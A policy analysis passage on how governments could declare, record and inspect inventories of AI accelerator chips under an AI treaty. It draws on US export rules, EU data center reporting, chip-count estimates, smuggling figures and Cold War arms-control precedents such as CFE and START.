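Governments drawing up a first declaration would still have something to start from. In 1990 the Americans compared the Soviet list with satellite photographs and years of their own estimates, and a government that received a list of accelerators would want similar material. Some exists already, in export licensing, energy regulation, company accounts and satellite images. Officials created most of the government records for other purposes, so each omits something that a data exchange would need:

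| Record | Chips | Site | Owner | How often | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cluster reports, 2023 to 2025 | Total computing power only | Yes | Yes | When a company acquired a cluster; quarterly under a proposed rule | Commerce Department |
| US export licenses | Model and number allowed | Recipient's address | Recipient | Each license | Commerce Department |
| EU data center database | No | Yes | Yes | Yearly | European Commission and national governments; the public sees combined figures |
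| Chinese industry ministry's published figures | Total computing power only | No | No | From time to time | Everyone |

### The American cluster reports

President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI came closest to requiring a declaration by site. It directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to clusters in a single data center that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

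An Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI training. A cluster therefore needed roughly 100,000 H100s to reach the threshold, or half as many at 8-bit precision. Few if any clusters were that large in 2023.

The order covered total computing power but not the number or model of chips that supplied it. A company with 100,000 H100s and a company with 50,000 chips twice as fast would have reported the same figure. An inspector could have counted the chips at either company, but would also have needed to know the model and have an agreed figure for its speed to check the report.

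In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed quarterly reports but never finalized the proposal. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Most American records since then have come from export rules, which do not cover chips that an American company buys and installs in the United States, the country with the most AI chips.

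### What the export rules record

Export controls can produce detailed records because an exporter that needs a license has to say what it wants to ship, how many and to whom. But the coverage depends on which destinations require a license, and the list has changed repeatedly.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) offered foreign data centers a standing approval instead of a license for each shipment. In return, approved operators had to submit reports and admit American officials for reviews. This could have produced something like a declared site, with a list of holdings and a right to visit, though only for operators that applied.

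Within four months, in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) split the program into a universal approval for companies from close allies and a national approval for others, according to a law firm's summary, Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. The split was part of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. The rule also capped most countries outside the allied group at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s each through 2027. To apply the caps, BIS would have had to keep a running total for each country, the most complete record any government had planned.

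BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule and formally removed most of it in November 2026. It is unclear whether a data center approved under the 2024 program would still have to file reports.

The rule that replaced it, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" semiconductors for the chips, following the Trump administration's official name for AI. Exporters now need a license to send them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers diversion especially likely. American companies, and foreign companies with American parent companies, can receive the chips there without a license if certain reports are filed. The exporter or whoever passes the chips on must file these reports,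 according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Such reports describe transactions, so they don't show what an owner still holds. Suppose an exporter reports sending 2,000 chips to a data center in Johor, Malaysia, in January. The report is useful evidence of what arrived, but by December the owner may have moved 500 of the chips to Thailand and scrapped 30. CFE and START required states to declare what they still had, CFE every year and START every six months.

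The November rule also covers remote use of chips. Since an advisory opinion in 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not have bought. Now an exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or to their subsidiaries.

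BIS set the threshold for "large" at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 that is about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, less than 1 percent of the size at which Biden's order required a cluster to be reported. Linked data centers count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting chips among connected buildings.

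Data centers have to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly, and may need a license if a customer's identity changes after the chips arrive. This should leave records at many companies, but BIS will not automatically get a list, because a data center that finds no restricted customers does not need a license.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. Like CFE's exemption for tanks awaiting export, this exemption depends on the equipment's stated purpose. An inspector could count 5,000 chips in a hall without learning whether they were recommending videos or training a language model.

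Two narrower rules add to these records. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 possible that January. Applicants must list remote users from certain countries and show that sales of the model to China stay below half of its sales to American customers. This gives BIS some information about the domestic market, but not about individual sites. A year earlier, a rule in the Federal Register (2025) tightened reporting by factories that make advanced chips, for transactions with newer customers. It is more selective than START's factory monitoring because it focuses on customers BIS does not yet know well.

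The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have some means of verifying their location. As introduced, it would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. This record would be the closest American equivalent of New START's unique identifiers, but it would leave out chips that stay in the United States. The bill was still only a proposal on 30 October 2026, when Tavenner (2026) interviewed, for *Should We Track AI Chips?*, a co-author of a study of the idea from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

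### Malaysia looks for its importers

The new American rule soon showed that an importing country may know little about who imports advanced chips. On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the government had asked Washington for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia needed the names to stop unauthorized re-exports. CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) attributes the request to a lack of proper records on chip customers in the country.

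Malaysia knew far more about its data center sites than about the chips in them. It had 117 approved data center projects and planned to notify all of them once Washington had officially communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The approvals are a decent start on a list of sites, but an approved project may not have been built yet, and approval alone does not show which chips a site holds.

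The trade ministry was already trying to reconstruct some past shipments. In November it said it had never cleared Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, or its Malaysian affiliate Speedmatrix. AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reported that the ministry was working with customs officers to find out whether chips the two companies had imported had since left for other countries. Such an inquiry has the same weakness as the American questions about Russian arms in Armenia. Without a list from the time of the shipment, officials have to rely on invoices, customs forms and the companies' own accounts.

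Washington may not have a complete list of importers to hand over. American companies design most of these chips, but factories abroad make them, and the chips may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching a user. A chip made in Taiwan and installed in a server there can reach Malaysia without going through American customs. Before November 2026, most such sales to Malaysia also needed no license.

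The United States and Malaysia each hold part of the record of a chip sale but, unlike the parties to CFE, have no standing arrangement for comparing their records. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls, which gives them a reason to cooperate. On 12 November Malaysia said it was considering a law to oversee data centers and their use of advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited in 박 (2026), *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*.

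### European and Chinese figures

The European Union keeps a register of data centers, which it created to track energy use. Under its energy efficiency law of 2023, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report their name, location, owner and operator to a European database each year, along with their electricity and water use, floor area, and measures of server and storage capacity. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt.

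The 500-kilowatt threshold is low enough to be useful, since that much power would run about 500 H100s at roughly one kilowatt each, including each chip's share of the server. But the register doesn't record the model or number of accelerators, so a site with 10 megawatts of equipment might be training AI models or processing card payments. The public sees figures only for groups of data centers. The register would be most useful for making a first declaration complete, because it would show a government which buildings to ask about.

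China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology publishes national totals for "intelligent computing", which is mostly computing for AI. It gave 90 exaflops (90 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) for the end of 2024 and 788 exaflops for mid-2025. Chinese companies cannot have installed that much equipment in six months. Apparently the later figure counts operations at a lower precision, which the same chips perform several times faster. NATO's and the Warsaw Pact's artillery counts in 1989 were also hard to compare because the two alliances used different definitions.

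Even when the precision is known, the total could represent very different numbers of chips. At 16-bit precision, 788 exaflops could come from about 800,000 H100s or from 5.3 million H20s, a weaker model that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The ministry presumably added up the total from more detailed returns from provinces and operators. Outsiders see no list by site, so they cannot check individual entries against buildings.

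### Counting from company accounts and satellite images

The best public counts come from Epoch AI, an American research group that studies trends in AI. Koopmanschap and Barten use its figures to divide up the world's supply:

| Frontier AI chips | Millions |
|---|---|
| Produced worldwide | 20.2 |
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 |
| Not traced to a company, attributed to China | 1.12 |
| Other owners, some small and some unknown | 3.36 |
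| Housed in facilities that Epoch identified (15 percent of the total) | 3.0 |

The last row overlaps with the others. At least 12.7 million chips have a known owner but no identified site, even if every chip in an identified facility has a known owner. Compared with a data exchange, this is an estimate of totals by company, with locations for only a minority of chips. Locations are scarce partly because Epoch looked only for facilities large and visible enough to check through public sources.

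Researchers usually estimate production by taking the part of a chip designer's reported quarterly revenue that came from accelerators and dividing it by an average price. If a company earns $30 billion from accelerators, it sold 1 million at an average price of $30,000, 1.2 million at $25,000, or 750,000 at $40,000. The price is uncertain because large customers negotiate discounts and because some revenue comes from whole servers or networking equipment. Google's TPUs are also difficult to count this way because Google designs them largely for its own data centers, so they have no ordinary sale price.

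Analysts assign chips to owners by comparing these totals with what buyers disclose, such as equipment spending and announcements of new clusters. The method works well for a few very large American companies, less well for private cloud companies, and hardly at all for buyers who use intermediaries.

Epoch compiled a list of candidate sites from public sources and earlier research, then confirmed details with building permits, company documents and satellite images. Cooling equipment is the most useful feature in the images, because nearly all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. An analyst can estimate how much power the site can support from its cooling equipment, then estimate the number of chips from that power.

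Each step of the estimate adds error. A building with cooling for 100 megawatts has room for 100,000 accelerators if each one, with its share of the server, draws one kilowatt. It has room for only 50,000 of a newer model that draws two kilowatts, though those may do more work. The building may also be half empty. Nobody has agreed to count a finished data center as full, the way START counted empty silos as holding missiles.

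Estimates of the number of sites also vary widely. In a 2023 study cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, Pilz and Heim estimated with 70 percent confidence that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts. They thought this range was probably too low because their sources missed many Chinese facilities and many that companies run for themselves. They also estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100s. Both estimates include all data centers, most of which do ordinary computing.

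Koopmanschap and Barten use the chip counts to estimate how large a secret cluster could be. They reason that much of the 4.5 million untraced chips could probably be traced with more work, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, and that a hidden cluster could not be much larger than that.

This calculation is sensible, but it subtracts one large estimate from another. If the estimated world total is 5 percent too low, another million chips are missing from the table. American estimates of the weapons missing from the Soviet list in 1990 were unstable for the same reason. The world total also counts all chips produced, including those that have since failed or gone into storage.

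Epoch's count is more reliable for particular owners and sites than for the world total. If a government declared 20,000 accelerators at a data center, but permits and photographs indicated a 300-megawatt building full of cooling equipment, the other parties could ask whether the site held more accelerators than declared.

### Smuggled chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have supplied some of the demand. Tavenner reports an estimate that they moved over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is equivalent to one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026.

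American indictments and investigative journalism have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, whose combined shipments set a minimum for the total smuggled. Researchers at Epoch AI and at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, then built statistical models to estimate how much smuggling had gone undetected. Jacob Feldgoise, the CSET researcher Tavenner interviewed, says it matters a great deal whether 50 or 90 percent of the trade is undetected.

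Any estimate of the total number of smuggled chips depends on how much smuggling is assumed to remain hidden. If known schemes had moved a hypothetical 50,000 chips, the true total would be 100,000 with half of all smuggling hidden and 500,000 with nine-tenths hidden. The detected cases are also a poor sample, since investigators presumably catch careless smugglers more often than careful ones. CNAS's estimate for 2024, published in 2025, ranged from 10,000 chips to several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000.

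The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has better sources than the public. It uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' voluntary admissions and visits to foreign customers. These have led to prosecutions, but Feldgoise considers the present system inadequate for AI chips. The chips also pass through many intermediaries, so a smuggled chip often has valid paperwork for the first part of its journey. For example, the maker's records may show a lawful sale to a distributor in Southeast Asia even though the chip is now in Shenzhen.

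The estimated 450,000 smuggled chips equal a little over 2 percent of world production, but about 40 percent of the 1.12 million in Epoch's Chinese category. An error in the smuggling figure could therefore change an estimate of China's holdings considerably while barely affecting the world total. Smuggled chips would also be the awkward part of a Chinese declaration, since a company that listed them by model and site would be telling American investigators where they are.

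### Chips made in China

Outsiders know less about how many accelerators Chinese companies make than about how many Nvidia makes. Huawei's Ascend chips are the best known, and Cambricon is one of the smaller producers. Huawei is a private company and does not publish Ascend sales, so analysts cannot estimate the number sold by dividing revenue by price. They rely instead on factory capacity, the share of chips that work, supplier reports, and leaks.

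Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differ by about 100,000 or more. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C model in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies some 300,000 of that model alone in 2025. Neither figure came from a count of chips leaving a factory. Kessler had a motive to give a low number, because a high one would have suggested that his export controls were failing, while Huawei had a motive to give a high one.

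Some of the uncertainty is about what to count. Bloomberg reported that Huawei might produce as many as 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing, and each 910C chip contains two, so 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 910Cs. An analyst who mistook dies for chips would overestimate China's output by a factor of two. Some dies in earlier Ascend chips came from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which had made them for a customer that turned out to be connected with Huawei. Those chips could appear in an estimate of Chinese production, in an estimate of illicit imports, or in both.

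Elsewhere, such ambiguities are easier to resolve because production passes through very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. It also dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Its order books could be compared with the sales that Nvidia and Google's suppliers report. Huawei and its Chinese manufacturers hold the corresponding records for Ascend chips made in China, and no foreign government has a right to see those records.

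## What a declared inventory of accelerators would have to contain

A treaty on AI could give foreign governments a right to the records that Huawei, Nvidia and their customers now keep private. Researchers have published several proposals for what states would hand over, and the proposals differ most on the smallest holding that should be listed.

### Five proposals

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a directory of who owns each chip. Governments would follow a chip from the factory through packaging to the buyer, and its last holder would be responsible if it disappeared. The directory would change whenever an owner resold or damaged a chip. If an owner claimed to have lost a large number at once, the other governments could investigate. Baker adds each chip's location and the machines that make chips, in an appendix meant as an illustration, not a recommendation.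 Data-center chips would be allowed only in factories, data centers, stores and destruction plants, or in transit between them for a limited time. A chip found anywhere else would be a violation in itself, as a missile found outside its permitted locations was under START.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that states may also need to register data centers that have no AI chips but could later house them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) would have organizations confidentially declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for. It describes a register of individual chips as helpful but not strictly necessary.

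Only *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full draft treaty. They want governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Under their draft, each state would submit its first register within 120 days and a new one at least every 90 days.

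| Proposal | What goes on the list | Smallest holding covered |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Owner and unique identifier of each chip | No figure; individual buyers may be exempt |
| Baker | Location, specifications and identifier of each chip; chipmaking machines | No figure; cutting-edge AI chips |
| Scher and Thiergart | Owner and location of chips; data centers that could house them | For example, a data center drawing 1 megawatt, or about 1,000 H100s |
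| Baker and colleagues | Ownership and use of clusters | Thousands of high-end chips |
| Scher and colleagues | Location, type, number, identifiers and connections of chips | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |

An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100. The draft treaty's threshold is 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely cross the threshold by accident. Scher and colleagues chose the number based on how long training would take. Their treaty would start to monitor training runs at 10²² operations, which would take 16 H100s about a week, and ban them at 10²⁴, which would take about two years.

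The argument for a low threshold is that developers can link distant data centers and train one model across all of them. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a run that needs 100,000 H100s uses 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which is too little to stand out. But governments would struggle to enforce a threshold of 16. Scher and colleagues themselves judge that a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find, one with 1,000 may or may not be, and one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

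A threshold of about 1,000 H100-equivalents looks more workable for a first data exchange. Scher and colleagues mention a staged version in which states would declare data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those above 10,000 in the following thirty days. They worry that the delay would give states time to hide smaller clusters.

A state could also stay under any reporting threshold by splitting its chips among buildings. If the threshold were 1,000, it could keep 900 in each of 100 buildings and leave 90,000 off the list. A regional total for accelerators in small clusters, like the one CFE required for the personnel carriers of internal security troops, would be hard to check, but it would at least commit the state to a number.

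### What counts as one accelerator

In March 2025 Nvidia announced a rack of its forthcoming Rubin chips as the NVL144. By January 2026 it was calling the rack the NVL72, though the number of chips had not changed. Each Rubin package, the sealed part that holds the silicon and its memory, contains two dies, and Nvidia had switched from counting dies to counting packages. A state with 1,000 of these racks could truthfully declare either 144,000 or 72,000 accelerators. Huawei's 910C, also made of two dies, has the same ambiguity.

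The package is the best unit to count because it is the smallest thing that people can count without breaking it. An inspector would have to open the package to see the die inside. A rack or server is easy to see but may be half empty. Boards differ between designs, and in Nvidia's GB200 servers two packages share a board.

START's negotiators had a similar choice, because a missile can be separated into stages. According to a US Army information paper, *Historic Background*, the main item they counted was the first-stage motor. Every missile needed one, and the package can serve the same purpose in an inventory of accelerators.

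Another START rule covered missiles that inspectors could not see. In the treaty text reproduced by Equipo Nizkor, a human-rights organization, a launch canister counted as containing a missile from the time it left the plant where it was loaded until the missile was launched or removed for elimination. A sealed server could likewise count as holding as many packages as its model normally holds, unless the state opened it to show that some were missing. This would somewhat overstate holdings, as START's count of empty silos did, but it would avoid disputes over the contents of each sealed server.

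### Names, memory and firmware

Even "H100" is not precise enough to define a type, because Nvidia sells a version that plugs into an ordinary server slot and runs about a quarter slower than the one in its large training systems. The draft treaty therefore specifies the faster version.

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* dealt with names through a protocol that listed every existing type of tank, aircraft and other limited equipment. The parties updated those lists periodically, and the updates did not count as amendments, so no parliament had to ratify them. This method suits accelerators well because new models come out much faster than new tanks do. Each entry could give the maker's part number, the dies in a package, the memory and the highest speed at a stated precision. A new model could count at its maker's highest published speed until the consultative commission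 agreed on a figure, so that a state could not keep the newest chips off the list by delaying agreement.

The inventory needs a separate column for memory because speed alone can give a misleading picture of what a state has. The draft treaty covers any cluster with more speed or more memory than 16 H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes in total. An H200 is as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so ten H200s exceed the memory threshold. The original H20, which Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market, has 96 gigabytes. Fourteen of them also exceed the threshold, although together they are only about as fast as two H100s.

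An inventory would have to specify whether it lists what a chip does today or what it could do, because firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, can limit its performance. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast one of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released software that removed the limit. If the inventory listed current speeds, a state could declare slow chips and speed them up later without moving them.

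START counted warheads by assigning a number to each type of missile, regardless of how many a missile actually carried. An inventory of accelerators could likewise assign a speed to each type. An accelerator model would get a lower speed only if its maker had permanently disabled part of the silicon. CFE was about as strict with personnel carriers, since the Soviet army had to weld ammunition racks into some of them before they no longer counted under the treaty.

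The inventory also needs a rule for which chips count. Shavit leaves out gaming cards, whereas Scher and colleagues find no clear line between AI chips and others and would include any chips that can train or run AI models, if a cluster of them is fast enough. Scher and Thiergart borrow the American export-control definition, which officials have already had to revise. With a named list, everyone knows which chips are included, while the cluster rule could also cover an unlisted chip if someone installed thousands of them together.

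### Campuses, landlords and tenants

Suppose a property company owns a campus of four buildings, a cloud company owns the 48,000 accelerators in them, and an AI developer rents most of the computing time. All three might report the same 48,000 chips to their government, or each might assume that another had done so. The simplest rule is that whoever runs the machine halls reports the chips and lists their owner and the landlord in separate columns. The developer stays off the inventory because cloud customers can be replaced in an afternoon, and they belong in the separate declarations of use that Baker and colleagues propose.

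CFE's chart of declared sites had the right structure for such a campus. The campus could have one entry, as a garrison did, with a line for each hall. Each hall could have a permanent record number, as CFE's regiments did, and keep it even if its tenant changed. An inspector could then check one hall's declared figure without counting the other three.

The inventory would also have to define each site's boundary. START's site diagrams did this and included reference points with coordinates, according to the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. When the parties agreed to move a boundary, they recorded the change in a separate numbered series of joint statements, as the US State Department's *Supplemental Documents START Treaty* (2002) shows. Both practices would work for data centers.

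START's diagrams showed roads and railways because missiles leave by them, but data centers can also pool their work over a cable without moving any chips. The draft treaty treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between separate machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if their owners network them to work together. Two campuses joined by fast fiber would therefore be two sites but one cluster. The list needs a number for the site and a number for the cluster, because inspectors visit sites while the limits apply to clusters.

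### In transit, in storage and abroad

CFE's exemption for equipment passing through the treaty area would not make sense for a worldwide list, because no area would lie outside it. START is a better model because a missile in transit still counted as its owner's, and the owner had to report the move. An accelerator could stay listed under the sender until the receiving site reported its arrival. The draft treaty would go further and require 14 days' notice of every planned transfer, approval by an international technical body, and a chance for inspectors to watch.

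Broken chips would also remain on the list. Under the draft treaty, they count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction, much as missiles damaged beyond repair stayed in START's totals. This is sensible because a government can easily call a working chip broken, and an inspector may not be able to tell. Counting broken chips also means that the maker's repair depot must be a declared site, since thousands of returned chips may be waiting there.

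The CFE Treaty offers a good precedent for retired chips. According to the US commentary on *Article IX*, it restricted decommissioned equipment to a few declared sites and limited how many items a state could hold awaiting disposal. Without such a limit, a state could accumulate a large reserve of "retired" accelerators.

The inventory should include chips in storage because technicians can install them within days or weeks. The CFE Treaty counted tanks in designated permanent storage, under separate rules (reprinted by SIPRI). Each alliance could have 20,000 tanks, but only 16,500 in active units. An AI treaty could similarly set a lower limit for installed accelerators than for all accelerators, if the parties trusted that stored chips would stay in storage.

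Military accelerators are harder to inventory. If a treaty exempted military data centers, a government could sign a defense contract with a cloud company and take an entire campus off the list, much as Moscow tried to do with its naval infantry in 1990. The 1991 settlement suggests a better rule, which is to count equipment of a listed type whichever service holds it. Governments would object to foreign visitors at military data centers, but they could list these sites without opening them to inspection. START's memorandum included facilities that inspectors could not enter, as the Federation of American Scientists' commentary notes. Scher and Thiergart also advise governments not to put AI data centers inside sensitive military facilities.

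Data centers abroad need a different rule from CFE's, under which the United States listed its own tanks in Germany because American officers commanded them. An American company's data center in Johor is under Malaysian law, and Malaysian officials can enter it, so Malaysia should list it. The United States should also report it as an overseas holding, so that the two lists can be checked against each other. The total should count these chips only once, as New START's database did for a visiting bomber listed at two bases.

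If the host country is outside the treaty, only the owner's government can report the chips. If it doesn't, they would appear on no list, like the missiles that Moscow gave East Germany. The draft treaty would mostly prevent such cases, since parties would normally refuse to send chips to countries outside it.

### Six months at one campus

Suppose state A's list for 1 January shows 48,000 accelerators of one type at a campus called Ashford. Its records for the next six months are:

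| Date | Entry | Change | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Opening list | – | 48,000 |
| 12 March | Moved to A's Redhill campus | −4,000 | 44,000 |
| January to June | Failed chips returned to the maker | −700 | 43,300 |
| January to June | Replacements received | +500 | 43,800 |
| 1 July | Closing list | – | 43,800 |

State B can check this against A's other entries. Redhill should have gained 4,000 accelerators. If the maker's depot is also in A and sent the replacements from its shelves, it should have gained 200, since it took in 700 and sent out 500. The three sites together still have 48,000 (43,800 + 4,000 + 200). The total falls only when the maker destroys some of the returned chips and obtains a certificate.

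Unique identifiers allow a second check. Of the 48,000 identifiers on the January list, 4,700 should have left Ashford and 43,300 should still be there in July, along with 500 new ones. If B finds 43,800 identifiers but 2,000 of the old ones have been replaced by unreported ones, the list is wrong even though the total is correct. The draft treaty requires serial numbers or other identifiers only "where available", and Scher and Thiergart warn that an ordinary serial number will not stop a determined cheat.

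Moving 4,000 of the 48,000 accelerators to Redhill would fall below CFE's 10 percent threshold for notifications, since it is a change of only 8.3 percent. But 4,000 accelerators would be a reportable cluster on their own under every proposal that gives a size. A fixed number, perhaps 500 chips, would be a better threshold than a percentage.

Reporting every change, as START required, would produce far too many messages. Ashford returns about 27 failed chips a week. A country with five million accelerators failing at the same rate would return about 400 a day, while the two parties to New START together sent almost six notifications a day. Under the draft treaty, each failed chip would also have to wait 14 days and receive approval before it went back to the maker. One monthly message for each site, with the identifiers of all returned and replacement chips, would give other governments nearly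 as much information.

### How often to send the list

Ashford's failure rate of about 3 percent a year is an assumption, and a real rate could be higher. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, 59 percent of them from GPU problems. If each GPU problem had ruined a different chip, the failure rate would be about 10 percent a year, though engineers can clear many faults by restarting the machine. At 10 percent, Ashford would return 2,400 chips in six months instead of 700.

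New purchases would make the list out of date much faster than failures. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown at that pace since 2024. If a country's total computing power grows equally fast and it retires nothing, then after *t* months it is 2^(*t*/9) times as large:

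| Time since the last list | Growth in computing power | Share of current total missing from that list |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 152% | 60% |
| 6 months | 59% | 37% |
| 3 months | 26% | 21% |
| 1 month | 8% | 7% |

An annual list like CFE's would therefore omit more than half of what a state had by the end of the year. START's six-month interval worked because missile forces changed slowly and the parties reported most changes within five days. For accelerators, the draft treaty's 90 days is a reasonable interval, as long as states also report large deliveries when they happen. Data center operators could probably meet this schedule. Shavit points out that they own most of these chips and are well placed to track them and report transfers.

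Most of the growth will come in jumps, when a new hall opens and tens of thousands of chips arrive within weeks. If states had to give 30 days' notice of a new hall, as START required for a new missile store, the other parties would learn of it before the next list.

### The case against disclosure

Companies would have good reason to object to such an inventory, because an entry for each data hall would show how much computing power a company has, when it is expanding and whose chips it buys. A rival could use these figures to judge when the company might train its next large model. If the inventory goes to foreign governments, the company would also have to trust those governments not to pass it to their own AI firms.

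The second objection is that coordinates and chip counts would give an attacker a list of targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear bases despite a similar risk, and that states could protect data centers through deterrence and shielding. The largest data centers are also hard to hide, so declaring their locations reveals little. This reply is stronger for locations than for contents, because a satellite cannot show which of ten large buildings holds the newest chips. It is also at odds with the draft treaty, whose drafters count it as an advantage that chips gathered in declared facilities are easier to disable if a state breaks the rules. That is unlikely to reassure a government that fears an attack on its data centers.

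Military sites combine both problems, since the number of accelerators at an intelligence agency's data center suggests what the agency can do with them.

The simplest safeguard is to limit who sees the list. Under New START, each government could publish only three totals for the other side. CFE figures were more open, and the UK government's *Vehicle & Aircraft Holdings* (2014) gave British holdings by type as well as those of other countries. The draft treaty would send the register to its international technical body, much as states send their nuclear accounts to the IAEA. National totals by type could be public while only a few officials saw the entries for each hall. That would keep companies' details from competitors and the press, but a leak could still expose them.

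Rounding also helps in the public version of the inventory, but inspectors need exact figures. If states rounded the figure for each hall to the nearest 1,000, counts of 43,800 and 44,499 would both appear as 44,000. A government with 200 halls could hide up to 499 accelerators in each, or almost 100,000 altogether, without making a false entry.

A third answer is to hand over the exact list in sealed form. Philippe, Glaser and Felten proposed this for arms control in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), with North Korea as their example. For each hall, the state writes down the entry, adds a long random number and runs both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code and that nobody can practically reverse. The other parties receive only the codes. When they choose a hall to inspect, the state reveals that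 entry and its random number. The inspectors repeat the calculation, and if the result matches the code they hold, the state has not changed the entry since submitting the list.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, an ordinary laptop could calculate the codes for every possible entry in seconds and look for the match, because 50 types of accelerator and counts up to 100,000 allow only about five million entries for a hall.

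Sealed entries would normally prevent State B from doing the arithmetic that linked Ashford, Redhill and the depot, but a different kind of code, called a Pedersen commitment, would allow it. To seal a count *m* with a random number *r*, State A calculates *g*^*m* × *h*^*r*, where *g* and *h* are fixed public values in a form of arithmetic that makes the calculation very hard to undo. Multiplying the codes for two halls gives a valid code for the sum of their counts, so State B could confirm that the three sites still add up to 48,000 without learning how many accelerators any of them has. State A would also have to prove that no count is negative. Otherwise it could enter minus 5,000 for an empty hall and hide 5,000 chips in another.

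Sealing the list prevents other governments from comparing all of it with what they already know, as the Americans did with the Soviet list in 1990. B would have to ask about one building at a time. If a satellite showed a new data center, B could demand the entry for those coordinates, and A would have to produce one that matched a code already handed over or admit that it had none. But B would not learn that a 300-megawatt building was listed with only 20,000 accelerators unless it had some other reason to ask about that building. A compromise would be to leave the locations open and seal the counts and types, since the locations of large data centers are the part of the list that other governments are most likely to know already.

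## Checking an accelerator inventory and settling differences

A data hall may hold tens of thousands of accelerators, most of them under metal cooling plates inside closed servers, so inspectors could not count them the way CFE's teams counted tanks. They would have to check a sample and work out how much they could infer about the rest.

### Inspecting a declared data center

Suppose Ashford, the hypothetical campus in the ledger, lists 42,800 accelerators, each with a unique identifier and a rack position. After State B's inspectors arrive, they draw identifiers at random from the list, and the operator has to show them those chips. A technician opens each server that holds one, and an inspector reads the identifier.

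Under New START, once inspectors named a base, its staff had an hour to stop moving missiles. Ashford would need a similar freeze, because a technician can carry an accelerator from one hall to the next in a backpack. For the same reason, inspectors should reveal the identifiers a few at a time.

Because this check draws numbers from the list, it can find listed chips that are missing but not chips that were never listed. To find those, inspectors need a second sample. They pick rack positions at random from the floor plan, open the equipment there and look up each chip's number in the list.

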